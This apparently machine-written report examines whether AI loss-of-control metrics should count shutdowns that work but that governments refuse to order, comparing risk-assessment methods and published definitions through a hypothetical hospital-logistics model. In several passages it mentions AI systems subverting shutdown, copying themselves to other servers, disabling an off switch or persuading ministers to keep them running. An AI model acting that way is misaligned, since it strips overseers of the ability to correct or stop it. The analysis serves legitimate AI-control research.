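# Whether AI loss-of-control metrics should count shutdowns that are possible but politically blocked

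## What a loss-of-control metric measures and where a refused shutdown falls

In AI risk research, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. Many of the worst outcomes that researchers worry about would follow a loss of control, because people who can still stop a system can usually limit the damage it does. Some researchers therefore want to estimate how likely it is, much as nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Such an estimate is a loss-of-control metric.

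A loss-of-control metric should clearly count a system that keeps running after engineers have tried to shut it down (to stop it, or withdraw it from service). A refused shutdown is harder to classify. It would work, and someone aware of the danger has called for it, but those with the authority decline to order it for political or economic reasons. Nobody appears to have argued in print about whether a loss-of-control metric should include refused shutdowns, so anyone weighing the two sides has to piece them together from work on related questions.

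### Event trees and end states

The method behind these estimates is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). An analyst breaks an accident into a chain of events, gives each event a probability, and combines the probabilities into a frequency, such as once in ten thousand years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the agency's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the method's two main diagrams, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initial event and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard works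 or fails.

A short event tree for AI might start with a dangerous system in operation and then branch on whether anyone detects the danger, whether someone with authority orders a shutdown, and whether the shutdown works.

| Detected | Ordered | Works | Where the path ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The system runs on and nobody knows of the danger |
| Yes | No | – | The system runs on and people know of the danger |
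| Yes | Yes | No | The system runs on in spite of the order |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The system stops |

The analyst finds the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities at its forks, each conditional on what happened earlier.

A path's end state is the condition at which the path stops and the analyst counts it. Ideally the end state would be the harm itself, meaning deaths and injuries. Reactor analysts often stop sooner, at damage to the reactor core, which they count even if no radioactive material escapes and nobody is hurt. The NRC defines core damage as the core losing its cover of coolant and heating up so far that analysts expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage, in enough of the core to harm public health off site if the material escaped.

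Core damage is thus a surrogate end state, an intermediate condition that analysts count in place of the final harm. Its frequency stands in for the risk of death from cancer, which the NRC wants a plant to raise by no more than 0.1 percent among people living nearby. The agency uses the surrogate because it is easier to compute. To estimate cancer deaths, analysts would also have to model the containment building, the weather and the evacuation. A second surrogate, the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, stands in for prompt deaths. The NRC's goals are 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for large early releases. According to EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, these figures leave some margin against the underlying safety goals.

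*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) criticizes how analysts report one surrogate, core damage frequency. It points out that they present the figure as a constant, sometimes with a confidence interval, although it describes the arrival rate of a random process and rests on assumptions about that process. American regulators have not treated such figures as decisive. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the figures informed decisions for decades without being formally required, and a proposed rule would now require them.

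The nuclear industry has also had to rethink its surrogate for new designs. For advanced reactors, EPRI (2025) proposes a preventive metric under the heading "loss of control of radioactive materials", measured by core damage frequency or something similar. It also offers guidance on showing that a surrogate is consistent with the safety objectives above it. It is sensible to require that an AI surrogate be shown to be consistent with its safety objectives too.

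### How far the method has come for AI

AI analysts have even more reason to want a surrogate than reactor analysts do, because the catastrophes they study have not happened and there is no record to count. A former ExxonMobil engineer observes in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* that no one can look up how the last ten superintelligent machines turned out. The review is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts cannot validate a risk model until they have outcomes to check it against, yet the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes. Using an intermediate end state does not remove this difficulty, but it shifts some of the estimating to things people can test, such as whether monitors catch misbehaviour and whether the off switch works in a drill.

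One attempt to carry PRA over to AI comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, CARMA. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the ways in which an AI system differs from a power grid. An engineer can divide a grid into generators, lines and transformers, find a failure rate for each, and combine them. A neural network does not divide up like that, and it may discover ways of failing that nobody drew on the diagram. (The "works" fork is a good example: a valve has no way of learning how to stay open.)

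Under the CARMA framework, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge and its points of contact with the world. They trace pathways from each hazard to a harm and estimate likelihood and severity in broad, order-of-magnitude bands. They deliberately avoid point probabilities because there is no body of past cases to derive them from. Wisakanto and colleagues also choose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. A workbook then gathers the estimates into a report card. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of those colleagues.

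The pathways in the CARMA framework extend to harms to individuals, society or the biosphere, and their steps can be social as well as technical. An assessor could therefore include a government's refusal to stop a system as a step, but the framework's suggested formula for likelihood does not specifically prompt this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows. The refusal would be included in the last probability, not estimated separately.

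Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI estimate risk by multiplying how often something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. Experts supply a range for each quantity. The researchers intend the method to cover loss of control eventually, but nearly all their testing has been on cyberattacks. They describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as still at an early stage.

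The 22-expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reached a similar conclusion, finding no consensus on which diagram suits which AI risk. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. That assumption would fit the short event tree poorly, because a country that depends on a system too heavily for any minister to stop it will probably also have trouble stopping it cleanly. Participants also warned that a model covering only some of the possible scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues think loss of control is especially hard to map because it has no historical analogues. They expect the field to need several models, since finding out whether a system has crossed a risk threshold is a different task from finding out which safeguard helps most. They do not propose a surrogate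 end state for AI.

### The metric and its three terms

One candidate for that role is *the irrecoverable loss of human ability to correct or shut down an AI system*. Like core damage, it comes some way before the final harm, but its wording leaves much more open to interpretation, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a model schedules medicine deliveries, assigns hospital beds, and settles bills between hospitals and suppliers for a whole country. The regulator finds that the model has begun to act outside its instructions in ways that could become very dangerous, and calls for a shutdown. The operator's engineers confirm that they could shut it down that afternoon. The government keeps the model running because a shutdown would mean weeks of disrupted care and unpaid suppliers.

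Whether a refused shutdown counts as "irrecoverable" depends on how strictly the term is read. A refusal can end with a change of minister, whereas oxidised reactor fuel stays oxidised. A strict reading therefore excludes the hospital case for as long as the government could still change its mind in time. A looser reading would include it once the refusal had gone on long enough to make the harm unavoidable, or once the hospitals had lost the staff and manual procedures they would need to cope without the model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues raise a similar problem in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). A definition requiring "no clear path to regaining control", they note, doesn't settle whether control counts as lost when people could regain it, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. To classify refusals, the metric would need some kind of time limit, which its wording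 doesn't include.

Whether humans can still stop the model depends on which humans count. In the example, the engineers can stop it and the ministers can tell them to, but the regulator can only ask for a shutdown, and the patients cannot even ask. Human ability is intact if it is enough that some human can stop the model. If the body responsible for acting on the danger must be able to stop it, that ability is gone, and the government removed it, not the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could bring down civilisation, leans toward the second reading, since it makes the practical capacity to intervene depend partly on whether "responsible actors have effective authority".

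That leaves "ability", which can mean a working off switch or something more demanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes the capacity to intervene depend on whether people can interrupt the relevant parts of a system while essential functions continue, and it includes society's dependence on the system among its variables. By that standard, the hospital model is already hard to control, although its switch works. A minister might sincerely say that the country *cannot* turn it off. It helps to distinguish inability, where there is no working means of stopping the system, from unwillingness, where there is one but nobody with authority uses it. The hospital case is one of unwillingness, though growing dependence would bring it closer to inability each year.

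### The "ordered" fork

The hospital case follows the "yes" branch at "detected" and the "no" branch at "ordered" on the event tree. It never reaches "works", which creates a small technical problem, because a refused shutdown is by definition one that *would* have worked, and nobody can test that without giving the order. Some of the paths that end in a refusal would have ended in a failed shutdown anyway, so an analyst who wants to separate inability from unwillingness has to estimate how many. The "no" branch at "ordered" also includes cases that are not refused shutdowns, such as when nobody has called for one, or when officials look at the evidence and honestly conclude that the danger is slight.

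Some safety engineers could easily fit the government's decision into their analysis. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts examine every person and component that issues commands in a system, and they routinely ask what happens if a necessary command is never given. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this method to AI and treats loss of control as the result of graduated degradations in a control system. A withheld stop order fits this approach fairly well, but that does not mean it belongs in a metric of human ability.

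A system that resists being stopped is a different problem. If the hospital model had copied itself to other servers or disabled the switch, the path would fail at "works" even if the government ordered the shutdown. The two cases are harder to separate if the model persuades ministers to leave it on, because the system is then partly responsible for the refusal.

If nobody has noticed a danger, the failure comes earlier, at "detected". Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones. MIRI's essayist gives the example of a rarely used refinery valve that is stuck open until someone urgently needs to close it. An off switch that nobody has tried could also have a hidden failure. In a refused shutdown, people have already noticed the danger, but they may still not act on it. In the essayist's old industry, a severe enough risk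 is supposed to shut down the whole plant, but companies typically exhaust every other option first, "often including motivated reasoning".

Whether the end state should include refused shutdowns is partly a policy question, and nuclear regulators have faced the same kind of problem. When the NRC's staff compiled a glossary of risk terms, they declined to write formal definitions for terms such as "large release frequency." Defining these terms would set a broad precedent or underpin other decisions, so the commissioners might have to approve the definitions.

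People who would exclude refused shutdowns want the metric to count only the inability to stop a system. They would argue that a government that can stop a system but decides not to still has control and is using it badly. In their view, counting that decision as loss of control would turn an estimate about machines into a forecast about politics, and engineers could not improve the result by building a better off switch.

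Those who would count politically blocked shutdowns want a wide metric, which includes both shutdowns that are impossible and shutdowns that are refused. They argue that a dangerous system that keeps running does the same harm whether operators can't shut it down or officials won't allow it. If refusal turns out to be the most likely reason a needed shutdown doesn't happen, a metric that assumes officials will order the shutdown will understate the risk.

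## How published definitions of AI loss of control treat a refused shutdown

Anyone building a loss-of-control metric would probably start from a definition published by a government or an expert panel. The main definitions don't explicitly cover refused shutdowns, so the best way to compare them is to apply each to the hospital case.

In that case, the model has begun to act outside its instructions, and the government won't let the engineers stop it. Some definitions cover the model's behaviour and would count the case whatever the government did. A definition supports counting refusals only if the result would change had ministers ordered the shutdown that same afternoon.

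### Definitions that turn on the system's behaviour

In September 2025 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would estimate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which is a list of things an AI system might do. The system might behave contrary to its instructions, break its operators' rules, exceed its intended scope or subvert a shutdown mechanism, and there are several more. An "or" joins the items, so one is enough. The hospital model qualifies as soon as it acts outside its instructions, and it would still qualify if ministers had switched it off within the hour. (Aviation uses the term in a similar way, for an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path.)

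The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control as the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The engineers in the hospital case can shut the model down, so the shutdown part of the definition doesn't apply. But they have arguably lost the ability to direct it reliably. If so, the case counts as loss of control, again for a reason unrelated to the refusal.

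Stix and colleagues argue against reading "reliably direct" so broadly because it would include minor mishaps, such as an OpenAI agent buying something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They also point out that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. A model that runs a country's hospital supplies and payments would meet that condition far more easily than a shopping agent, so their objection doesn't rule out the hospital case.

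The causes of loss of control that the Code's entry lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification, and all of them concern the model or what it does. The list is open-ended, since the Code says the risk "may emerge" from these things, but a government weighing the consequences of a shutdown would be an odd addition. This makes it hard to defend a wide metric by arguing that humans can't "reliably" shut a model down if doing so depends on a minister's willingness to order it. Elsewhere the Code mentions harm that takes extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo, but as a feature that can contribute to a risk being systemic, not as part of the definition of loss of control.

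California's Senate Bill 53 is harder to apply. Stix and colleagues report that it includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models should identify, respond to and report. That doesn't settle whether a refused shutdown counts as loss of control. The duties also fall on developers, but in the hospital case the government is refusing the shutdown, and the developer may have reported everything and offered to stop the model.

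### "Outside of anyone's control"

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the last condition to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible".

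This change affects whether a refused shutdown can count as loss of control. The 2025 wording excludes the hospital case on two grounds. The government is still in charge, and it has a clear path to regaining control of the model, since a minister can sign an order and the engineers will carry it out. The 2026 wording covers cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly", and the government is refusing because of the disruption a shutdown would cause. Bengio and colleagues don't quantify "extremely costly", but weeks of disrupted care across a whole country could reasonably qualify.

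Both conditions in the 2026 definition have to hold. Cost matters only once a system is outside anyone's control, and a government that can reverse its decision tomorrow hasn't lost control in the ordinary sense. On the plainest reading, the hospital case fails the first condition, so it isn't loss of control however costly a shutdown would be.

One could reply that control might mean directing what a system does, rather than only being able to switch it off. Nobody chose what the hospital model is now doing, and perhaps nobody can correct it without stopping it. On that reading, nobody controls the model, and regaining control would be very expensive. The sentence allows this reading, but the rest of the chapter counts against it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems, and they expect it to involve a system using its capabilities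 in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. They name three conditions: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The hospital model clearly meets the deployment condition, but nothing in the case suggests that it could prevent the engineers from switching it off.

A case in which the model talks ministers out of a shutdown would fit the 2026 report's definition better, since the report includes persuasion among the relevant capabilities. The report also discusses economic and strategic pressure, though mainly as an influence on where companies deploy AI and how much they spend on safeguards. The same pressure could make a government reluctant to withdraw a system after a warning.

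*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is more specific about whose control matters. It describes a system that departs so far from its authorised constraints that "the human operator is no longer able" to prevent, constrain or reverse the results. In this definition, the operator loses that ability because of the system's departure from its constraints. The hospital's operator has the means to stop the model but lacks permission, and even if a company under government orders could be described as "no longer able" to act, the cause in this case is the government.

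In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the 2026 wording but interprets it more broadly. He divides the "extremely costly" scenarios into adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental cases, which have structural causes. One example of an accidental case is a society so dependent on AI systems that people are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off".

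That is very close to a refused shutdown, but Gruetzemacher's phrase suggests an inability to decide, perhaps because several governments are each waiting for another to move first, whereas the government in the hospital case has heard the regulator and said no. A cabinet that discusses the regulator's warning every month and always postpones a decision could count as either. Gruetzemacher's example also fits poorly with the definition it is supposed to illustrate, because Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter to active loss of control and treat over-reliance as a separate, passive kind.

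Gruetzemacher also considers shutdowns that would do much more harm. The framework is meant for catastrophes, and its most drastic measures include shutting down power infrastructure, which could affect people on life support around the world. A few weeks of unpaid suppliers would be minor by comparison. Still, Gruetzemacher does treat officials' willingness to act as a factor in the risk. Leaders who know that an emergency shutdown would do only manageable harm are more likely to authorise one, so secure food and medicine supplies and spare power capacity make a catastrophe less likely. This is a good reason to estimate willingness somewhere in a risk assessment, but it doesn't show that an unwilling government has lost control.

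### Passive loss of control

The 2025 Safety Report covered both active and passive loss of control, and the House of Lords Library summarised its account in a briefing for a January 2026 debate. Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines the people who are supposed to control it, and passive when people stop overseeing AI systems properly. They might stop because the systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because they trust automated decisions too much. Competition might also push organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

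Passive loss of control occurs when people stop overseeing a system. The hospital case doesn't fit that description, even though people keep the model running, because the regulator was watching closely enough to find the problem and call for a shutdown. On the event tree from the previous section, neglected oversight usually leads to a "no" at "detected", while a refusal is a "no" at "ordered". Better monitoring might help a country that has stopped paying attention, but it won't do much if the government has already read the report and decided not to act.

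Passive loss of control can still lead to a refused shutdown. The government in the hospital example finds a shutdown unbearable because the country has come to rely on the model, and the 2026 Safety Report calls that growing reliance passive loss of control. A country might therefore drift into passive loss of control for years and notice only when its government refuses a shutdown.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from a conference that Singapore organises, explicitly includes the passive kind. In the July 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. They add that this includes "passively ceding control". The 2025 edition had almost the same definition, with an extra mention of artificial general intelligence. (Bengio is on the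 steering committee, but the Consensus has kept "no clear path" even though his Safety Report dropped the phrase five months earlier.)

Most readers would probably say that a minister who refuses a single shutdown has not "ceded" control, because the government has looked at the evidence, made a choice and kept the power to change its mind. But if no finding, however alarming, would ever lead the government to stop the model, its oversight is a formality and "ceding" seems the right word. Analysts could look for this in advance by asking officials what evidence would make them order a shutdown, and by checking whether the hospitals have kept a manual fallback that would make such an order believable.

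The 2026 edition of the Consensus also describes loss of control that follows from a deliberate human decision to release highly autonomous systems. This weakens one argument for a narrow metric, that a deliberate human choice can never cause loss of control. But people may be unable to recall a system after releasing it, whereas the hospital government can still stop its model after refusing to do so.

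The Consensus discusses something quite like a refusal under system safety, not under loss of control. It says that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its system, the risk depends largely on how the company responds. The company might escalate the problem quickly, or it might "downplay it in order to focus on other priorities". The placement is only mild evidence for the narrow side, because the Consensus sorts topics for researchers, and a topic listed outside loss of control can still matter to a loss-of-control metric.

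### RAND's definition and the overall results

The definition most favourable to a wide metric comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study that the UK government commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The study defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This wording covers oversight that fails because the tools break or because nobody uses them. In the hospital case, the regulator did its part, and oversight would have worked if ministers had acted that afternoon. They didn't, so the model carries on unconstrained.

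Somani and colleagues may not have had refusals in mind, since the warning signs they describe (deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication) are all things a model does. They also treat escalation as a separate stage, and complain that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. That suggests the incident has begun before anyone decides whether to respond. They recommend that governments agree on a shared definition, and the existing ones give very different results for the hospital case.

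| Definition | Deciding words | Does the hospital case count? | Would a prompt shutdown change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "contrary to its instruction" | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | Unclear, and only through "direct" | No |
| California SB 53 | "critical safety incidents" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safety Report 2025 | "no clear path to regaining control" | No | No |
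| Safety Report 2026 | "outside of anyone's control" | No, though "extremely costly" pulls the other way | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | "no longer able" | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 and 2026 | "passively ceding control" | Unclear, but more likely if the refusal is permanent | Yes, if the refusal counts as ceding control |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | "fails to adequately constrain" | Probably | Yes |

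The last column matters most for choosing between a narrow and a wide metric. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition includes the hospital case, but a metric built on it would count every disobedient model and give no information about refused shutdowns.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to avoid the disagreement by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. A scenario qualified if it could reasonably fit at least one of four definitions: the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the 2025 versions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. The hospital case would therefore have qualified under the bill's definition alone.

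They then placed the 12 scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the system from doing more damage and halting the harmful process it has already started. This gave them three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers limited harm that people can easily contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment of 2011. Stix and colleagues do not regard these events as loss of control.
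- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this group.
- **Strict loss of control** covers permanent harm on the largest scale, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios are here.

In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the affected systems offline while the AI resists. In the hospital case, by contrast, the engineers are not locked out, and the hospitals are running normally, which the government wants to preserve.

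The hospital case's classification depends on what makes harm "hard to interrupt". Its persistence is very low if only technical difficulty counts, because the engineers need just one afternoon to shut the system down, but it could be high if political difficulty counts as well.

Stix and colleagues' description of the axis gives some support for counting a refused shutdown. Their obstacles to interrupting harm include "coordination failures" between people, as well as missing technical knowledge and limited resources. They also expect harm that lasts longer to cost more, which is equally true when the harm continues because a minister refuses a shutdown.

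Persistence already depends partly on the country, because resources and coordination vary between countries. Counting political refusal would add to this: the same model might score low under a bold government and high under a timid one, and its score could fall overnight after an election. A better objection to counting refusal is that it differs from a coordination failure. People in a coordination failure generally want the harm to stop but can't organise it, while the government in the hospital example could easily organise a shutdown but doesn't want one given the current consequences.

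On balance, political difficulty seems to belong on this axis, because the axis concerns how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and a determined government can make that very hard. But a high persistence score would then no longer be good evidence that anyone had lost control, since the people in control might just be refusing to shut the system down.

Apollo's own graph can't settle the question, because Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence. They used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, which puts all 12 scenarios on a diagonal line. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy. For damage of *D* dollars, the score on each axis is:

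100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1 scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores about 62. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the damage adds only about two points, so a refusal would usually make little difference to a score. Near the threshold, however, it could change how the case is classified. Suppose the hospital model would do $1 billion of damage if the engineers stopped it that afternoon, and $2 billion if ministers delayed. The delay would raise the score from about 61 to 63 and move the case from deviation to bounded loss of control, even though the model and its off switch were the same.

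## The argument that a refused shutdown is a governance choice

Supporters of a narrow metric would object to that last result, because only the ministers' delay moved the case across the threshold. They see a refused shutdown as a choice about how to govern, and they would count even a terrible choice in an assessment of the government rather than as a loss of control over AI.

This argument rests on what control means, whether some refusals are justified, the oddity of forecasting a decision one is about to make, and the remedies and data available. This report reconstructs most of it from work on control, decision theory and auctions that does not apply its ideas to refused shutdowns.

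### Whose control

A person or institution that can stop something but chooses not to still controls it. A parent who lets a child stay up late hasn't lost control of bedtime. Published definitions mostly fit this idea. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found that they generally describe people losing an *ability* to manage, direct or intervene in what AI systems do. One of the starkest definitions, from the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 set of policy proposals, describes a system becoming "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The government in the hospital case has made no effort to contain the model, so the case doesn't meet that definition.

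The difficulty is deciding whose control to assess. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control therefore always depends on who has it and on the level of the goal, from daily operations to long-term strategy. The paper considers three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. In the hospital case, the engineer at the switch is an individual, while the operator, the regulator and the government are coordinated groups.

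One party can have control while another lacks it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who steals the goods he was hired to deliver. The driver is in control of the truck, but the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries. The best reply to the argument that a refused shutdown is a governance choice compares the regulator to the delivery company. If the regulator wants to stop a dangerous model but ministers keep it running so that hospitals stay supplied, the regulator has lost control even if the state has not.

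A regulator that could only ever ask for a shutdown can still lose control, because control can be indirect. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which steers its drivers with rules and bonuses without touching the wheel. This is a reply to the objection that nobody can lose a power they never had, but its strength depends on how ministers used to respond. If they had always acted on the regulator's warnings, the regulator could reliably get dangerous systems stopped, and now it can't. If they had usually ignored the warnings, it had little control to lose, and the reply is much weaker.

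The question becomes harder at the scale of humanity, which has "no defined locus of authority". A government that refuses a shutdown does not act for all of humanity, and people in neighbouring countries may face the same danger without having any say. A metric defined by *human* ability to shut a system down therefore has to specify who acts for humanity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead places loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. By that standard, the hospital case might be a loss of control before the ministers meet, but their refusal would not contribute to it.

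Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and argue that being in control depends on the second. This distinction is more awkward for the narrow side. A heater might be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if someone has capped its output to save fuel, the room will still get cold. They count this as a way of losing control. The hospital model's off switch resembles the capped heater because it works, but cost prevents anyone from using it.

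The narrow side can answer that whoever capped the heater can remove the cap. An owner who prefers a cold room to a large bill is getting what he wants. He controls the bill but not the temperature. In the same way, the ministers control the hospitals' supplies but not the danger from the model. This answer only partly succeeds, because a loss-of-control metric is presumably meant to measure the danger.

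Still, building the metric on Chin and colleagues' definition alone would be a mistake. They deliberately extend it beyond control of AI systems to control of anything people care about, with examples including a patient in a coma and a company that replaced too many of its customer service staff. A metric that broad would count many failed plans. The argument from meaning works well for a metric of what the state can do, but it doesn't show that the state is the right agent to measure.

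### Refusals that are justified

Suppose officials estimate that an immediate shutdown would kill 300 people through disrupted care. They also estimate that running the model for another month, while hospitals prepare a manual fallback, carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that would kill 100,000. The expected toll of waiting is 100 deaths. Not everyone would accept comparing expected deaths when one outcome is a catastrophe, but a government could reasonably do so. If the estimates are sound, ministers who refuse an immediate shutdown on this basis are acting responsibly.

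A wide metric, which counts politically blocked shutdowns, would record a government's decision not to shut down a system as a loss of control, just as it would if a model had disabled its own switch. A government could also improve its score by ordering shutdowns that did more harm than good. This seems the most serious objection to a wide metric, since elected governments exist partly to make such trade-offs. Both the objection and the reply to it are reconstructions.

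Chin and colleagues come closest to the issue when they discuss the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had correctly identified that the shuttle's rubber seals might fail in cold weather, but NASA's managers launched anyway under schedule pressure, and everyone on board died. Chin and colleagues treat this as a failure of decision-making and as a conflict between launching quickly and launching safely. They cite an official finding that the drive to reach 24 flights a year contributed directly to unsafe launches.

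*Challenger* is an easy case because the managers had a poor reason for ignoring the warning. Chin and colleagues also give an example closer to the hospital dilemma, in which a farmer in a famine eats the grain stores he needs for future seasons. They correctly describe this as a conflict between short-term and long-term goals, but a farmer who would otherwise starve before spring is right to eat the grain. Similarly, a government that puts the short term first has not necessarily decided badly.

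The best reply is to count only refusals that breach a shutdown criterion agreed beforehand. Before the hospital model went into service, the government, the regulator and the operator would write down which behaviour requires a shutdown, who must confirm it, and how long ministers have to act. They might agree that ministers must order a shutdown within 48 hours of the regulator confirming that the model has altered its own access rights. If the deadline passed without an order, the refusal would count. An honest finding that the danger was slight would not count, nor would refusing a shutdown that the criterion didn't require.

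This would stop the analyst from second-guessing the ministers' trade-off, because the metric would measure them against a judgment they had made themselves, when no hospital was about to cancel operations. It would also give the metric the time limit its wording lacks.

But a criterion that made sense at signing, when the model handled a tenth of the country's medicine deliveries, might be a bad one once it handles nearly all of them. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to revise goals as part of being in control. Their example is a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, who does better to book a later flight than to insist on the original plan. They also warn that goals can drift toward worse ones. The parties could separate sensible revisions from excuses by allowing changes to the criterion only when no call for a shutdown is pending.

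A worse problem is that a government with no criterion would score zero on refusals, because it would have nothing to breach. So would a government whose criterion was too lax for anything to trigger it. Analysts would need to report missing and lax criteria alongside the figure. With that addition, the reply resolves most of the objection, although the metric would still omit some plainly reckless refusals that broke no agreed rule.

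### Forecasting one's own decision

The next argument is more technical. If a metric is supposed to inform a decision, it shouldn't contain a forecast of that decision.

Analysts often draw decisions as influence diagrams, which, unlike the event tree, treat choices and chance separately. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) sets out the usual conventions. Squares are decision nodes, which hold the available choices; circles are chance nodes, which hold the possible outcomes of something uncertain; and diamonds are value nodes, which represent the consequences. Arrows show what influences what. The analyst gives each chance node probabilities, but looks for the best choice at each decision node, usually the one with the highest expected utility.

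A decision diagram drawn for the ministers uses a circle for whether the switch works, which is a matter of chance, and a square for whether to order a shutdown, which is their choice. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it keeps running, and the switch works 95 percent of the time. If the ministers order a shutdown, the risk falls to 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent. If they refuse, it stays at 20 percent. The ministers need to compare these two risks when deciding.

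Suppose an analyst turns the square into a circle and forecasts a 60 percent chance of refusal. The overall risk becomes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1, or 12.4 percent, which isn't the risk of either option. If the combined figure were low because the analyst expected the ministers to act, it could mislead them into thinking they didn't need to.

The reply is that one party's decision node is a chance node for everyone else. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) formalizes this for diagrams with several decision-makers. Once the analyst fixes a rule for how another agent will choose, that agent's decision node becomes a chance node, with probabilities given by the rule. If the analyst fixes a rule for every agent, only chance nodes remain.

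*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) models a case in which a defender makes a choice, an attacker responds, and the defender chooses again. The analysis works backward from the defender's last choice. The defender's choices are decisions in the defender's own problem, but the analysis treats them as chance nodes in the attacker's problem to predict the attack. It then uses that prediction to find the defender's best opening choice.

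A developer deciding whether to supply the hospital model can likewise predict what the government would do. The model's off switch offers less protection if ministers probably won't let anyone use it, so the developer should include the chance of a refusal when estimating the risk, as should an insurer or a neighbouring country. The ministers seem to be in a different position because the choice is theirs, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether people can forecast their own choices at all.

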